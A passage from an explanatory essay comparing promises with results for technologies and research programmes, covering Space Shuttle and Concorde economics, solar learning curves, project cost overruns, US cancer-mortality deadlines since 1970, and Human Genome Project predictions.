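Those two prices differ by a factor of 100, but part of the gap comes from how they were calculated. The $15 million was a marginal cost, meaning the extra cost of one more launch, in the dollars of the time. The $1.5 billion is an average that includes development, in 2010 dollars. In 1972 NASA expected to spend about $5.15 billion on development and, according to the GAO, the auditing agency of Congress, planned 581 flights by 1990. Spreading the development cost over those flights adds about $9 million to each, which raises the promised cost to $24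 million a flight, or roughly $130 million in 2010 dollars. The actual cost was about 12 times that.

The Space Shuttle had flown only 38 missions by the end of 1990. The low flight rate alone raised the cost of each mission, because NASA had to pay for launch pads, workshops and engineers whether or not anything flew. SpaceNews puts the cost of the programme up to the end of 2010 at $209 billion. Even if NASA had flown 581 missions for that money, each would have cost $360 million, nearly three times the promised cost.

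The financial case for the Shuttle depended on the number of flights. When NASA raised the planned number from 581 to 779 in 1973, its estimated saving over ordinary rockets grew from $5.2 billion to about $16 billion. Critics doubted that there would be enough cargo. According to PMView, a personal website on the Shuttle's history, the White House budget office objected that the plans assumed 57 flights a year, while all the cargo NASA and the Air Force launched from 1964 to 1969 would have filled only 51. That is eight or nine flights a year, and the Shuttle never flew more than nine. The match is partly a coincidence, because NASA could not have flown much more often even with more cargo. Preparing an orbiter for its next flight took months, and the loss of Challenger in 1986 grounded the fleet for more than two and a half years.

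Concorde, the British and French airliner, flew at twice the speed of sound, as its designers intended. By the late 1960s airlines had taken options to buy 74 of them later. These options committed the airlines to very little, so they were weaker evidence of demand than they seemed. Only British Airways and Air France bought Concordes, 14 in all. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options in January 1973, about nine months before the oil crisis, so the fuel prices that followed cannot have been their reason.

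Cellulosic ethanol is fuel alcohol made from stalks, grass and wood instead of grain. In 2006 President George W. Bush set a goal of making it competitive within six years. The following year Congress passed a law requiring 16 billion gallons of cellulosic fuel in 2022. Producers supplied less than 0.7 billion, about 4% of the target, and nearly all of that was methane from landfills and farm waste, which regulators had allowed to count since 2014. They supplied at most a few million gallons of cellulosic ethanol. Several companies opened full-size plants in the mid-2010s, but most closed within a few years.

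Self-driving cars came closer to their promised dates. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a paid driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, about three years late. Forecasts of large fleets were much less accurate. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Tesla began a small paid service in Austin in 2025, with employees in the passenger seats. By early 2026 Waymo was giving about 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, with around 3,000 cars.

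| Technology | Promise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Space Shuttle, flights | 48 a year | About 4 a year, never more than 9 |
| Space Shuttle, average cost (2010 dollars) | About $130 million a flight | About $1.5 billion a flight |
| Concorde | Options on 74 aircraft | 14 in airline service |
| Cellulosic fuel | 16 billion gallons in 2022 | Under 0.7 billion, almost none of it ethanol |
| Self-driving cars, first public use | By 2017 | 2020 |
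| Self-driving cars, numbers | Over a million in 2020 | About 3,000 Waymo cars in early 2026 |

The ethanol mandate was a programme goal rather than a forecast. By law, regulators could lower it when producers fell short, and they did so every year. Investors still relied on it when they built plants.

### Why solar panels became cheap

Solar panels cost more than $100 per watt of capacity in the mid-1970s, in today's money. By 2019 they cost less than 40 cents, and the price has fallen further since. The price fell by roughly 20 to 25% with each doubling of cumulative production, only a little faster than for Wright's aeroplanes, but solar panels have had unusually many doublings. A gigawatt of capacity takes one large reactor or about 2.5 million 400-watt panels (though the reactor produces far more electricity over a year). Panel manufacturers therefore get millions of chances to improve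 for each one that a reactor builder gets.

In *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020) tested whether this pattern holds across energy technologies, from household appliances to power stations. They call technologies that come in small, cheap units "granular" and those that come in large, expensive units "lumpy". Granular technologies had higher learning rates and took less time to grow from 1% to 50% of their market. But unit size accounted for only about a third of the variation in learning rates, and unit cost for about a fifth of the variation in how fast technologies spread, so most of the differences must have other causes.

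Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt looked for some of those causes in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (2020), using published learning rates for 12 low-carbon technologies. They sort technologies by design complexity and customisation. Design complexity depends on how many parts a technology has and how strongly they affect one another. In an interview with the journalist David Roberts, *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, Schmidt suggested testing for it by changing one part and seeing how many others have to change. A phone can take a better battery without trouble, but longer blades can make a wind turbine collapse. Customisation is the amount of redesign that each new site or customer requires. A solar panel in India looks much like one in Switzerland, but engineers have to design a biomass plant around whatever plant waste is available nearby.

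Schmidt told Roberts that solar panels benefited from both a simple design and a complicated manufacturing process, with hundreds of steps that engineers could improve one at a time. For example, they learned to slice silicon thinner and waste less of it. A stone axe is even simpler, but it takes only about five steps to make, so there is little left to improve.

This account fits the four disappointments fairly well. The Shuttle was one of the most complex machines ever built, with more than 20,000 heat-shield tiles, most of them uniquely shaped. Makers of cellulosic ethanol had to adapt their equipment to local crops, and dirt and stones in the bales damaged it. Britain and France built 20 Concordes, including prototypes. That is just over four doublings, so even if each doubling cut the cost by Wright's 20%, the last Concorde would have cost only about 60% less than the first. Self-driving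 cars are mass-produced, but their operators have to map each new city, test the cars there and get permission to run them.

The fit may partly reflect hindsight, because Malhotra and Schmidt already knew which technologies had become cheap when they sorted them. They themselves call for more systematic and repeatable ways to measure both traits. A stronger test would classify young technologies now and check their costs in 2040.

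Government money mattered too. Schmidt credits heavy German and Spanish subsidies with bringing solar power out of its niche when it was still the most expensive way to make electricity. American ethanol producers also had subsidies and a guaranteed market, but their costs hardly fell. Subsidies seem to work best on technologies that already improve quickly with practice.

Cheap solar panels have not eliminated electricity bills, and free uranium would not have done so either. In August 2020, a solar auction in Portugal set a record low price of 1.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, but households pay many times that, partly because they also need power at night.

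### What cost overruns measure

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, has measured how far their final costs exceed their budgets. His 2023 book *How Big Things Get Done* covers more than 16,000 projects of 25 types, and Alice Friedemann quotes its results in *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*. Only 8.5% of the projects met both their budget and their schedule, and 0.5% also delivered the expected benefits. The average cost overrun, after inflation, was 238% for nuclear waste storage, 157% for the Olympic Games, 120% for nuclear power and 1% for solar power. These figures are conservative because Flyvbjerg measures overruns from the last budget before final approval, not from the earlier, more optimistic budgets that politicians tend to announce.

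Benjamin Sovacool and Hanee Ryu of Boston University found a similar ranking in 662 energy projects from 83 countries. According to Laura Hurley's report on the study for the university, nuclear plants went over budget by 102.5% on average, while solar farms and power lines often came in under budget. The average project went over by about 40%. But Power Magazine reports that the projects together cost $1.358 trillion against budgets of $812 billion, an overrun of about two-thirds, so the most expensive projects must have overrun by more than the rest.

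A cost overrun is the amount by which a project's cost exceeds its estimate. We can use overruns to judge how far to trust a promise about cost, but not whether a technology is cheap. A reactor that came in exactly on a $15 billion budget would have no overrun and would still produce expensive electricity.

Averages can mislead here as well. In Flyvbjerg's data, 18% of information technology (IT) projects run more than 50% over budget, with an average overrun of 447%. Even if every other IT project had met its budget exactly, the average overrun across all of them would be about 80%. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) concludes that the average overrun for IT projects does not exist mathematically. The worst cases are so extreme that the average never settles on a stable value, however many projects researchers add.

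In software, too, a technology can improve quickly while individual projects go badly. Singh and colleagues used patents to estimate how fast 1,757 kinds of technology improve, and the fastest were mostly software, with rates of up to 228.8% a year. Yet a new payroll system for a health service can still go far over budget, because its builders have to fit it to one organisation's rules and records, and they do this only once.

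### Large projects that went well

Flyvbjerg's favourite success is a programme to build 20,000 schools and classrooms in Nepal, which he helped plan in the 1990s. He reports in *Four Ways to Scale Up* (2021) that it finished years ahead of schedule. He also praises the London Array, an offshore wind farm of 175 turbines that took two years and a month to build and cost $3 billion. Both projects were huge, but they are easy cases for his argument that repetition and speed make large projects succeed. Builders in Nepal used three basic designs, chosen according to the slope of the ground, and wind farms consist of identical turbines.

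China's high-speed railways are a better test of whether engineers can reduce customisation, because a railway has to suit the land it crosses. The Economist's *Why do big projects go wrong* (2023) says standard designs and factory-made parts, from tracks to viaducts, helped China build on such a scale. This suggests that engineers can sometimes reduce the customisation a technology needs if they set out to.

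The Guggenheim Museum in Bilbao opened in 1997 on time and within its budget of about $100 million, even though it is a one-off building of curved titanium with hardly any repetition. Its architect, Frank Gehry, first worked out the shapes in detail on a computer, so his team could catch mistakes before construction started. Malhotra and Schmidt's argument allows for this, since complex technologies are difficult partly because engineers can't easily simulate them. A museum's structure and weatherproofing are much easier to model than a reactor.

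Coal power is the most awkward case for the view that small units do better. Wilson and colleagues report that building bigger plants explains almost three-quarters of the fall in the cost of American coal power between 1908 and 1970. Reactor builders in the 1960s made their designs larger because this had worked for decades in the same industry, so their mistake was reasonable.

Studies of construction budgets give mixed evidence on whether larger projects have worse overruns. Sovacool and Ryu found that the risk of overruns rose markedly above 1,561 megawatts. An earlier study by Sovacool, Gilbert and Nugent covered 401 electricity projects built between 1936 and 2014. According to Grist's *Wind and solar are much less financially risky than other power projects*, it found that larger size meant worse overruns only for hydroelectric dams, while nuclear plants overran at every size. That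 finding weakens the case of companies that hope to fix nuclear costs simply by building smaller reactors. Small reactors would also have to be simpler, more standardised and sold in large numbers.

### When the price is not the problem

Some products fail even though they are small, simple enough and made in factories. The Segway, a two-wheeled electric vehicle that balances itself, went on sale in 2002. Its inventor, Dean Kamen, expected to be making 10,000 a week by the end of that year. The company sold about 140,000 before it stopped production in 2020, which is fourteen weeks' output at the rate he predicted. The machine worked well, but it cost about $5,000, many cities banned it from pavements, and most people could walk or cycle the same distance. Too few people wanted one at the starting price for production to grow and bring the cost down, as described by Wright's law.

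Asking what would have happened if a product had been free helps separate high cost from other obstacles. Concorde came close to testing this. The last unsold aircraft went to British Airways and Air France for a pound or a franc each, and no other airline bought one, so the purchase price was not what stopped them. Concorde used about as much fuel to cross the Atlantic as a jumbo jet carrying several times as many passengers. Because of its sonic boom, the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, which ruled out most of the routes an American airline might have flown. The ban was a legal limit, but it resulted from the aircraft's noise, which lobbying could not have reduced.

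Cellulosic ethanol fell short mainly because the plants that made it were unreliable and expensive. Producers never made enough to reach a second obstacle, the limited amount of ethanol the fuel system could take, which would have applied even if the ethanol had been free. Most American petrol contains about 10% ethanol, and maize growers already supplied nearly all of that. Another 16 billion gallons would have needed different pumps and many more cars able to burn blends with more ethanol, unless producers had made a fuel that could replace petrol directly.

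The Channel Tunnel went far over budget, and Flyvbjerg points out that demand reached only just over half its capacity, which could not be reduced once the tunnel was open. Poor estimates of cost and of use often go together. Conversable Economist's *Infrastructure projects history of understated costs and overstated benefits* (2021) summarises data that Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester gathered on projects from 1927 to 2013. Every category of project had cost overruns and benefit shortfalls on average, and the categories with the largest overruns tended to have the largest shortfalls. One explanation is that people seeking approval for a project have a reason to be optimistic about both costs and benefits.

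Self-driving cars were delayed at first mostly by technical problems. A car that can handle 99% of journeys still needs a driver on all of them if nobody can predict which ones it will fail. Law matters more now that some of the cars work. California suspended the permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian who had been hit by another vehicle. General Motors stopped funding the service a year later. Cheaper cars would not have saved the service, although lower costs will affect how quickly its competitor Waymo can expand.

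Ordinary cars were also slow to spread. Wilson and colleagues single them out as an exception in their data. Although cars are fairly small and made in factories, they took far longer to reach half their market than their size would suggest, because countries had to build roads and reorganise towns around them.

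## The war on cancer set deadlines before the problem was understood

Reactors and Concorde worked, but the promises about their cost and use proved wrong. The Americans who promised to conquer cancer in the 1970s faced a more basic problem, because nobody yet knew how a healthy cell becomes cancerous. They still set a deadline of 1976, the country's bicentennial.

### A cure by the bicentennial

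On 9 December 1969 the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer ran a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times*, and the *Washington Post* carried the same appeal. *Mr. Nixon: You Can Cure Cancer* (1969) suggested trying to conquer the disease by the bicentennial in 1976. It quoted Sidney Farber, a past president of the American Cancer Society: "We are so close to a cure for cancer." He thought the country lacked only the will and the kind of money and planning that had put a man on the Moon.

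The Citizens Committee also gave figures that should have made readers cautious. Surgery and radiation cured many patients, but drugs could cure only 4 of about 200 types of cancer and bring temporary remission in 17 more, which left nearly nine in ten types that drugs could neither cure nor put into remission.

In *Cancer Crusade*, Rettig (1977) traces the campaign to Mary Lasker, a philanthropist and veteran lobbyist for medical research. The committee shared her foundation's address, and one of her Washington lobbyists wrote the advertisement. The physician Solomon Garb helped shape her thinking with a 1968 book, in which he argued that the space programme had shown the value of a clear goal and that money could buy scientific talent. Her ally in the Senate, Ralph Yarborough of Texas, remembered experts testifying that a billion dollars a year would reveal the cause and cure of cancer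 within a decade. The government was spending about $200 million, which Yarborough said was less than Americans spent on ballpoint pens.

Congress adopted the 1976 deadline in 1970. In April the Senate set up a panel to recommend how to cure the major forms of cancer by then. That summer both houses unanimously declared the conquest of cancer "a national crusade to be accomplished by 1976". Rettig remarks that nobody in Congress, the National Cancer Institute (NCI) or the American Cancer Society called this "preposterous", and that scientists also kept quiet. They could all benefit from the resolution without having to take responsibility for it.

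In his *State of the Union Address*, President Nixon (1971) asked for an extra $100 million to look for a cure, without setting a date, and called for the same "concentrated effort" that had produced the atom bomb and the Moon landing. The National Cancer Act, which he signed on 23 December 1971, also set no deadline for a cure. According to the Lasker Foundation's *The Promise of the Cancer Moonshot*, the Act provided $1.59 billion over three years and gave the NCI's director broad authority to plan a national programme. The Nixon Library's *War on Cancer Subject Guide* (2023) notes that neither the Act nor the administration used the phrase "war on cancer", although the 1969 advertisement had already described "a war we can win".

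The 1976 date was therefore a programme goal set by campaigners and Congress. Frank Rauscher, a senior virologist at the NCI who became its director in 1972, came closer to a forecast in Newsweek's *The War on Cancer* (1971). He called a one-third cut in cancer mortality by 1980 and a two-thirds cut by 2000 "very real" targets.

### What researchers knew in 1971

Siddhartha Mukherjee's history *The Emperor of All Maladies* (2010) attributes the best-known objection to Sol Spiegelman, a geneticist at Columbia University. Spiegelman reportedly said that an all-out effort at that point would be like trying to land a man on the Moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. He was more hopeful about his own research, telling Newsweek that he and his colleagues were finding "central information about the nature of the cancer cell".

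That research concerned viruses. In 1970 Howard Temin and David Baltimore had independently discovered an enzyme that lets certain viruses, including some that cause cancer in animals, copy their RNA into DNA. Biologists had thought that copying went only from DNA to RNA. Spiegelman found the enzyme in eight cancer viruses, then tested about 120 leukaemia patients and found it most active in the sickest. A virus seemed a likely cause of human cancer, and a drug that blocked the enzyme seemed a possible treatment.

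But George Todaro, a young NCI researcher, found the same activity in normal human tissue. Temin himself said that a useful treatment would come immediately only with "fantastic luck". His caution was justified, because the kind of virus he studied causes very few human cancers. Other viruses do cause some, including most cervical cancer. In 1976, the year by which Congress had hoped for a cure, Harold Varmus, Michael Bishop and their colleagues reported that the cancer gene in a chicken virus closely matched a gene in the bird's own healthy cells. Researchers then began to find the genes whose damage leads to most cancers.

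The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the NCI's parent agency, and most biomedical scientists opposed the campaign's bill. Part of the dispute was over the Senate panel's proposal to move cancer research into a separate agency, though Congress eventually kept it within the NIH. In Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible*, Benno Schmidt, the financier who chaired the panel, later recalled critics charging that the campaign was taking money from other diseases and would waste it on applied research without the fundamental knowledge to make that research productive. The cancer centre denies both charges. By 1977, according to *How vision and leadership shaped the U.S. National Cancer Institute's 50-year journey*, Schmidt was telling Congress and the public that the programme would require patience.

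Casadevall and Fang (2016) generalize the objection in *Moonshot Science*, arguing that large research projects succeed when scientists already understand the basics and can concentrate on engineering. Physicists had understood fission since the late 1930s, before the Manhattan Project began, and Apollo's engineers could rely on Newton's laws, but nobody had equivalent knowledge of cancer in 1971.

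The rule is easier to apply in hindsight, since Farber and other experts believed they knew enough. Childhood leukaemia is also an exception, because doctors learned to cure it largely by trying drugs in different combinations, long before anyone knew which genes had gone wrong. Researchers could find a cure without understanding the mechanism, but they had no way to estimate how long it would take.

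### Deaths and survival tell different stories

Americans disagreed for decades about whether they were winning the war on cancer, partly because they used different measures. The simplest measure is the number of deaths. Newsweek expected cancer to kill about 330,000 Americans in 1971, and the American Cancer Society expects it to kill about 626,000 in 2026. Most of the increase comes from population growth and aging.

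Statisticians remove the effect of ageing by calculating the death rate in each age group and averaging those rates with fixed weights. The result is the age-adjusted death rate. Figures from the National Center for Health Statistics, rounded here, show how it has changed:

| Year | Cancer deaths per 100,000 people, age-adjusted |
|---|---|
| 1970 | 199 |
| 1980 | 208 |
| 1990 | 216 |
| 2000 | 200 |
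| 2023 | 142 |

Rauscher's targets were for cancer mortality to fall from its 1970 level by a third by 1980 and by two-thirds by 2000. Instead, it was about 5% above that level in 1980 and back at it in 2000. Even in 2023 it was only about 29% lower than in 1970. If it keeps falling by 1.5 to 2% a year, the country will reach the 1980 target in about 2027, almost half a century late.

Five-year survival, the share of patients still alive five years after diagnosis, shows much more progress. Newsweek reported that nearly 40% of patients survived in 1971, up from 20% three decades earlier. The American Cancer Society puts the figure at 70% in its 2026 statistics.

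Five-year survival rates can rise without anyone living longer. Suppose 100 people have a cancer that will kill each of them at 70. If doctors diagnose it from symptoms at 67, none of them survives five years after diagnosis. If doctors instead find it by screening at 63 and treatment does no good, all 100 still die at 70, but the five-year survival rate is 100% rather than 0% because doctors diagnosed them four years earlier. Epidemiologists call this lead-time bias.

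Screening can also find tumours that would never have caused harm. If 40 of 100 patients survive for five years, the five-year survival rate is 40%. If screening adds 100 people with harmless tumours, 140 of 200 survive, or 70%, but the same 60 people die. Something like this happened with prostate cancer, whose five-year survival rate rose from about 68% in the mid-1970s to nearly 100% in the early 2000s, largely because a new blood test found many small tumours.

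Gilbert Welch, Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin tested how far such effects distort the figures in *Are Increasing 5-Year Survival Rates Evidence of Success Against Cancer?* (2000). Across 20 types of cancer between 1950 and 1995, changes in survival correlated with changes in the number of people diagnosed, but not with changes in mortality. Rising survival for a particular cancer may still reflect better treatment, but showing this requires other evidence, such as a randomised trial or a falling death rate.

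John Bailar, a statistician who had worked at the NCI, therefore preferred the age-adjusted death rate. In *Progress Against Cancer?* (1986), he and Elaine Smith found that the rate had risen between 1950 and 1982 even as reported survival improved. They concluded that the country was losing the war, despite progress against several uncommon cancers, and recommended shifting research emphasis from treatment to prevention.

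Bailar returned to the question with Heather Gornik in *Cancer Undefeated* (1997). Cancer mortality in 1994 was still 6% higher than in 1970, although it had fallen 1% since 1991. They attributed much of the improvement to less smoking and better screening, and again called for more work on prevention. The paper was controversial. According to The Cancer Letter's *Critic Bailar Declares The Defeat Of Cancer Treatment* (1997), Bailar admitted that his call to shift two-thirds of the funds was a "rubber number".

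He was right about the first 25 years, but the 1% fall turned out to be the start of a long decline. His measure also leaves out some benefits. In 1971 the NCI was planning a trial to test whether women with breast cancer needed a radical mastectomy, in which surgeons removed the chest muscle along with the breast. Women turned out to survive just as well with less drastic surgery. That spared many of them pain and disfigurement without changing the death rate.

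### Deadlines for 2015, 2021 and 2047

Andrew von Eschenbach, a surgeon who became director of the NCI in 2002, set the most ambitious deadline. In February 2003 he announced a "challenge goal" of eliminating suffering and death due to cancer by 2015. People would still get cancer, but doctors would keep it from killing them or making them suffer. The Cancer Letter's *Alliteration And Prayer Were Andrew von Eschenbach's Tools* (2006) collects his statements about the goal. In June 2003 he said it was not unrealistic. By October he acknowledged that many colleagues had thought he had lost his mind.

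Von Eschenbach defended the "challenge goal" before the Senate as a forecast rather than a programme goal. In 2005 Senator Arlen Specter asked what would happen by 2015, and von Eschenbach replied that nobody told they had cancer would suffer or die from it. Specter asked whether he meant moving from two survivors in three to all three, and he said, "Yes, sir." Specter then asked about bringing the date forward to 2010. This would supposedly cost about $600 million a year on top of the NCI's $4.8 billion, an increase of one-eighth. When Specter pressed him on the date, von Eschenbach said only that the money would "accelerate the pace of progress and close that gap".

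By early 2006, when he was running the Food and Drug Administration, he said that only the timeline might be in question. In 2015, cancer killed nearly 596,000 Americans.

In January 2016, President Obama called for America to become the country that "cures cancer once and for all". The programme he announced, the Cancer Moonshot, had a much more modest official target under Vice President Joe Biden of making a decade's worth of progress in five years. That would double the pace of progress, while even the slowest reading of Dario Amodei's claim for AI implies a fivefold increase. *Shooting for the Moon: Can We Cut Cancer Mortality in Canada By 50% By 2050?* reports that the Moonshot received $1.8 billion and funded more than 240 research projects.

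Nobody can say whether the Moonshot met its 2021 target, because no list was published of what the decade of progress would include. The cancer death rate is a rough substitute. Meredith Shiels and colleagues at the NCI reported in 2023 that it fell by 1.4% a year from 2000 to 2015 and by 2.3% a year from 2016 to 2019, about 1.6 times as fast. But the Moonshot can hardly have caused that, since its funding only began in 2017 and research grants take years to produce treatments. Rapid falls in lung cancer deaths, which had begun by 2014, drove the improvement.

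In February 2022, President Biden relaunched the Moonshot with the goal of halving the age-adjusted cancer death rate within 25 years. The Cancer Letter's *NCI starts to unpack Biden's Moonshot 2.0 goal* describes how the institute's director, Ned Sharpless, presented it to his advisers eight days later. This goal has a date, an amount and an established measure, so people will be able to check whether it is met. Meeting it requires the death rate to fall by about 2.7% a year, roughly twice the average of 1.4% since 1991. If the rate fell by 1.4% a year, the total reduction by 2047 would be 30%. If it fell by 2.3% a year, as it did in the late 2010s, the reduction would be 44%.

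The original Moonshot funding ran out in 2023, and the White House programme ended with Biden's presidency in January 2025. The goal could still be met without either, but it will then be hard to work out how much the Moonshot contributed.

| Set in | Target | Deadline | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Conquest of cancer | 1976 | Missed; the death rate was still rising |
| 1971 | Mortality down by a third | 1980 | Missed; likely around 2027 |
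| 1971 | Mortality down by two-thirds | 2000 | Missed; still far off |
| 2003 | No suffering or death from cancer | 2015 | Missed; over 600,000 deaths a year |
| 2016 | Ten years' progress in five | 2021 | Nobody defined how to score it |
| 2022 | Death rate halved | 2047 | Open; needs a faster fall |

### What brought the death rate down

The American Cancer Society's *Cancer Statistics, 2026* reports that the cancer death rate fell by 34% between 1991 and 2023. It estimates that 4.8 million fewer people died than would have if the rate had stayed at its peak. The society credits less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment, but no single study neatly divides the whole fall since 1991 among them.

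Michael Thun and Ahmedin Jemal of the American Cancer Society estimated in 2006 that the decline in smoking accounted for about 40% of the fall in men's cancer death rate between 1991 and 2003. Women had taken up smoking later, and their lung cancer death rate had not yet started to fall.

In the broadest estimate, *Estimation of Cancer Deaths Averted From Prevention, Screening, and Treatment Efforts* (2024), Katrina Goddard and colleagues at the NCI used statistical models to estimate that prevention, screening and treatment averted 5.9 million American deaths from five common cancers between 1975 and 2020. They attributed 80% of the averted deaths to prevention and screening and 20% to treatment.

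| Cancer | Deaths avoided, 1975–2020 | Largest contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Lung | 3.45 million | Less smoking, 98% |
| Breast | 1 million | Treatment, about 75% |
| Colon and rectum | 940,000 | Screening, 79% |
| Prostate | 360,000 | Screening, 56% |
| Cervix | 160,000 | Screening, 100% |

Lung cancer dominates the total. Without it, treatment would account for nearly half of the avoided deaths.

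The 80% figure probably understates treatment's contribution, because the study left out leukaemia, lymphoma, testicular cancer and melanoma, for which drugs have made the greatest difference. The split between screening and treatment also depends heavily on the model. When seven teams modelled the fall in American breast cancer deaths up to 2000, their estimates of screening's share ranged from 28% to 65%.

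Treatment may also be contributing more than it used to. Nadia Howlader and colleagues (2020) found that among men, deaths from the most common type of lung cancer had recently fallen about twice as fast as new cases. Less smoking reduces both, so it cannot explain the difference, which is probably due to better drugs.

### Whether the programme succeeded late

Craig Thompson, then head of Memorial Sloan Kettering, argues that the National Cancer Act makes more sense as a long-term investment than as a moonshot. He says in the center's account that nobody in 1971 would have expected researchers to find the first cancer-causing genes in human cells within ten years. *Genome Chaos, Information Creation, and Cancer Emergence* credits the research that followed the Act with the leukaemia drug imatinib, the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), and immunotherapy. Casadevall and Fang add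 an unplanned benefit. When AIDS appeared in 1981, scientists already knew a good deal about the family of viruses that causes it, and the first effective drug, AZT, was a failed cancer compound from 1964.

Childhood leukaemia is the clearest success, but progress was well under way before the Act. The crucial idea of giving several drugs together dates from the 1960s. Newsweek reported in February 1971 that nine in ten treated children went into remission and that half were alive after five years, though those figures probably held only at the leading hospitals. Publicly funded trials did much to refine the treatment and spread it. Today about 90% of American children with the most common type survive for five years. Survival is better evidence of progress here than it is for screened cancers, because the untreated disease kills within months.

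The leukaemia drug imatinib took about four decades of research. In 1960 two researchers in Philadelphia noticed an abnormal chromosome in patients with chronic myeloid leukaemia. Others spent the next quarter century working out that it produces a faulty protein that makes the cells multiply. Chemists at the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy (now part of Novartis) then developed imatinib to block the protein, and American regulators approved it in 2001. Most patients who take such drugs can now expect to live nearly as long as other people. This is the sort of cure campaigners had imagined in 1969, but the disease accounts for only about one in 200 American cancer diagnoses.

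Immunotherapy helps people with more common cancers. The first of the modern drugs, which release the immune system's brakes, was approved in 2011 for advanced melanoma, a skin cancer that used to kill most patients within a year. In one large trial that combined two of these drugs, 43% of patients were alive after ten years. But many patients and many types of cancer don't respond.

These successes came 30 to 40 years after the Act, and it is fair to ask how much of the overall gain the Act produced. Researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer by 1950, and the Surgeon General warned the public in 1964. Much of the later fall in smoking came from taxes, advertising bans and restrictions on smoking, although the NCI did fund some of the research on how to help people quit. The smear test for cervical cancer was also older than the Act, and Newsweek was already crediting it with a sharp fall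 in deaths. *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer* argued in 2017 that research spending since the 1970s had not increased the number of cancer drugs approved each year or improved survival for most major cancers. The claim about approvals no longer holds up well, because they have risen a good deal since the early 2010s.

The Act probably sped up research that is now saving lives. But the largest reduction in deaths so far came from people giving up cigarettes or never starting, which required no new understanding of the cell. No one knows how much later imatinib or immunotherapy would have come without the Act, especially since companies and foreign laboratories did some of the essential work.

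The HPV vaccine shows how slowly even a highly effective product can reduce deaths. Harald zur Hausen's group in Germany linked the virus to cervical cancer in the early 1980s, scientists in Australia and at the NCI helped develop the vaccine, and it went on sale in 2006. The rate of new cervical cancers among American women in their early twenties fell by 65% between 2012 and 2019. Girls who had the vaccine at 12 in its first year are now about 32. Women are usually diagnosed with cervical cancer in middle age, so most of the deaths the vaccine will prevent would have happened in the 2030s or later.

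## Genome sequencing became fast while cures came slowly

When campaigners called for a cure for cancer in 1969, nobody knew which genes cause the disease. In 1986 Renato Dulbecco, a Nobel laureate who studied tumour viruses, proposed finding those genes first, by reading all of the human genome, which is roughly three billion chemical "letters" of DNA. The Human Genome Project, an international programme led by the United States, began in October 1990. Its planners allowed 15 years and $3 billion, and researchers finished in April 2003, more than two years early.

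Sequencing the genome, which means working out the order of its DNA letters, was a much better-defined task than curing cancer. Scientists could already do it on a small scale, and they could measure how much was left. Politicians and scientists also predicted what the sequence would do for patients, which was far harder to foresee.

### What Clinton and Collins promised

On 26 June 2000 President Clinton announced a rough draft of the human genome sequence at the White House. The leaders of two rival teams, Francis Collins of the public project and Craig Venter of the company Celera Genomics, stood beside him. In his *Remarks on the Completion of the First Survey of the Human Genome* (2000), Clinton said that genome science would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention, and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases". He thought it conceivable that "our children's children" would know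 cancer only as a constellation of stars. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, joined by satellite and called it a revolution in medicine whose implications "far surpass even the discovery of antibiotics", according to *The Fortunes of Genomic Medicine*.

Clinton gave dates for the sequencing data but not for any cure. He said both teams would publish their results later that year and a virtually error-free sequence would follow in less than three years.

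Collins had been more specific a year earlier. In a lecture to Massachusetts doctors, published as *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project* (1999), he imagined a patient called John, a 23-year-old smoker with high cholesterol, visiting his doctor in 2010. John has his cheek swabbed for 15 genetic tests. A week later he learns that his genes multiply his risk of lung cancer by six, of colon cancer by four and of heart disease by two and a half. His doctor prescribes drugs chosen to suit his genes, and these bring his risk of heart disease down to normal. John also gives up smoking because of what he has learned about his risk of lung cancer.

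In the same lecture, Collins was cautious about treatment, and his caveats have held up better than the test results he imagined for John. He told the doctors that common diseases arise from environment, lifestyle and "the small effects of many genes", and that separating these influences was still a formidable task. He also said that new drugs and gene therapies would generally need many more years of research.

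After Clinton's speech, a reporter asked when the big breakthroughs would start. According to the briefing transcript released by the White House (2000), Collins predicted that within ten years people would be able to find out which illnesses their genes made more likely. He added that "perhaps in another 15 or 20 years" there would be "a complete transformation in therapeutic medicine". He went on to describe the treatments of "15 or 20 years from now", so he probably meant 2015 to 2020 rather than 15 or 20 years after the first ten. Venter was more cautious, saying that nobody could predict which diseases would see breakthroughs first and that interpreting the sequence would take most of the century.

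People often quote a third date, around 2015, for when treatments would begin, about five years after the tests. It comes from *A Decade Later, Genetic Map Yields Few New Cures* (Wade, 2010), a *New York Times* review that attributes it to Collins at a news conference that day. The date isn't in the White House transcript, but Collins may well have given it at another press conference, which he and Venter held less than an hour later. He certainly expected drugs fairly soon. In *Implications of the Human Genome Project for Medical Science* (2001), he and the geneticist Victor McKusick wrote that genetic prediction would reach mainstream medicine in "the next decade or so", with designer drugs to follow.

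### How the predictions turned out

| Prediction | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually error-free sequence (Clinton) | Spring 2003 | Kept, though about 8% of the genome was still missing |
| People can learn their genetic risks (Collins, 2000) | 2010 | Kept as worded, but the tests predicted little |
| Tests and tailored drugs for patients like John (Collins, 1999) | 2010 | Mostly missed |
| First treatments (Collins, as reported by Wade) | About 2015 | A few arrived on time |
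| Complete transformation of treatment (Collins, 2000) | 2015–2020 | Missed, except for some cancers and rare diseases |
| Revolution in most diseases (Clinton) | No date | Has not happened yet |

The missing 8% was mostly repetitive stretches that the machines of the time could not put in order. Another group of researchers had filled them in by 2022.

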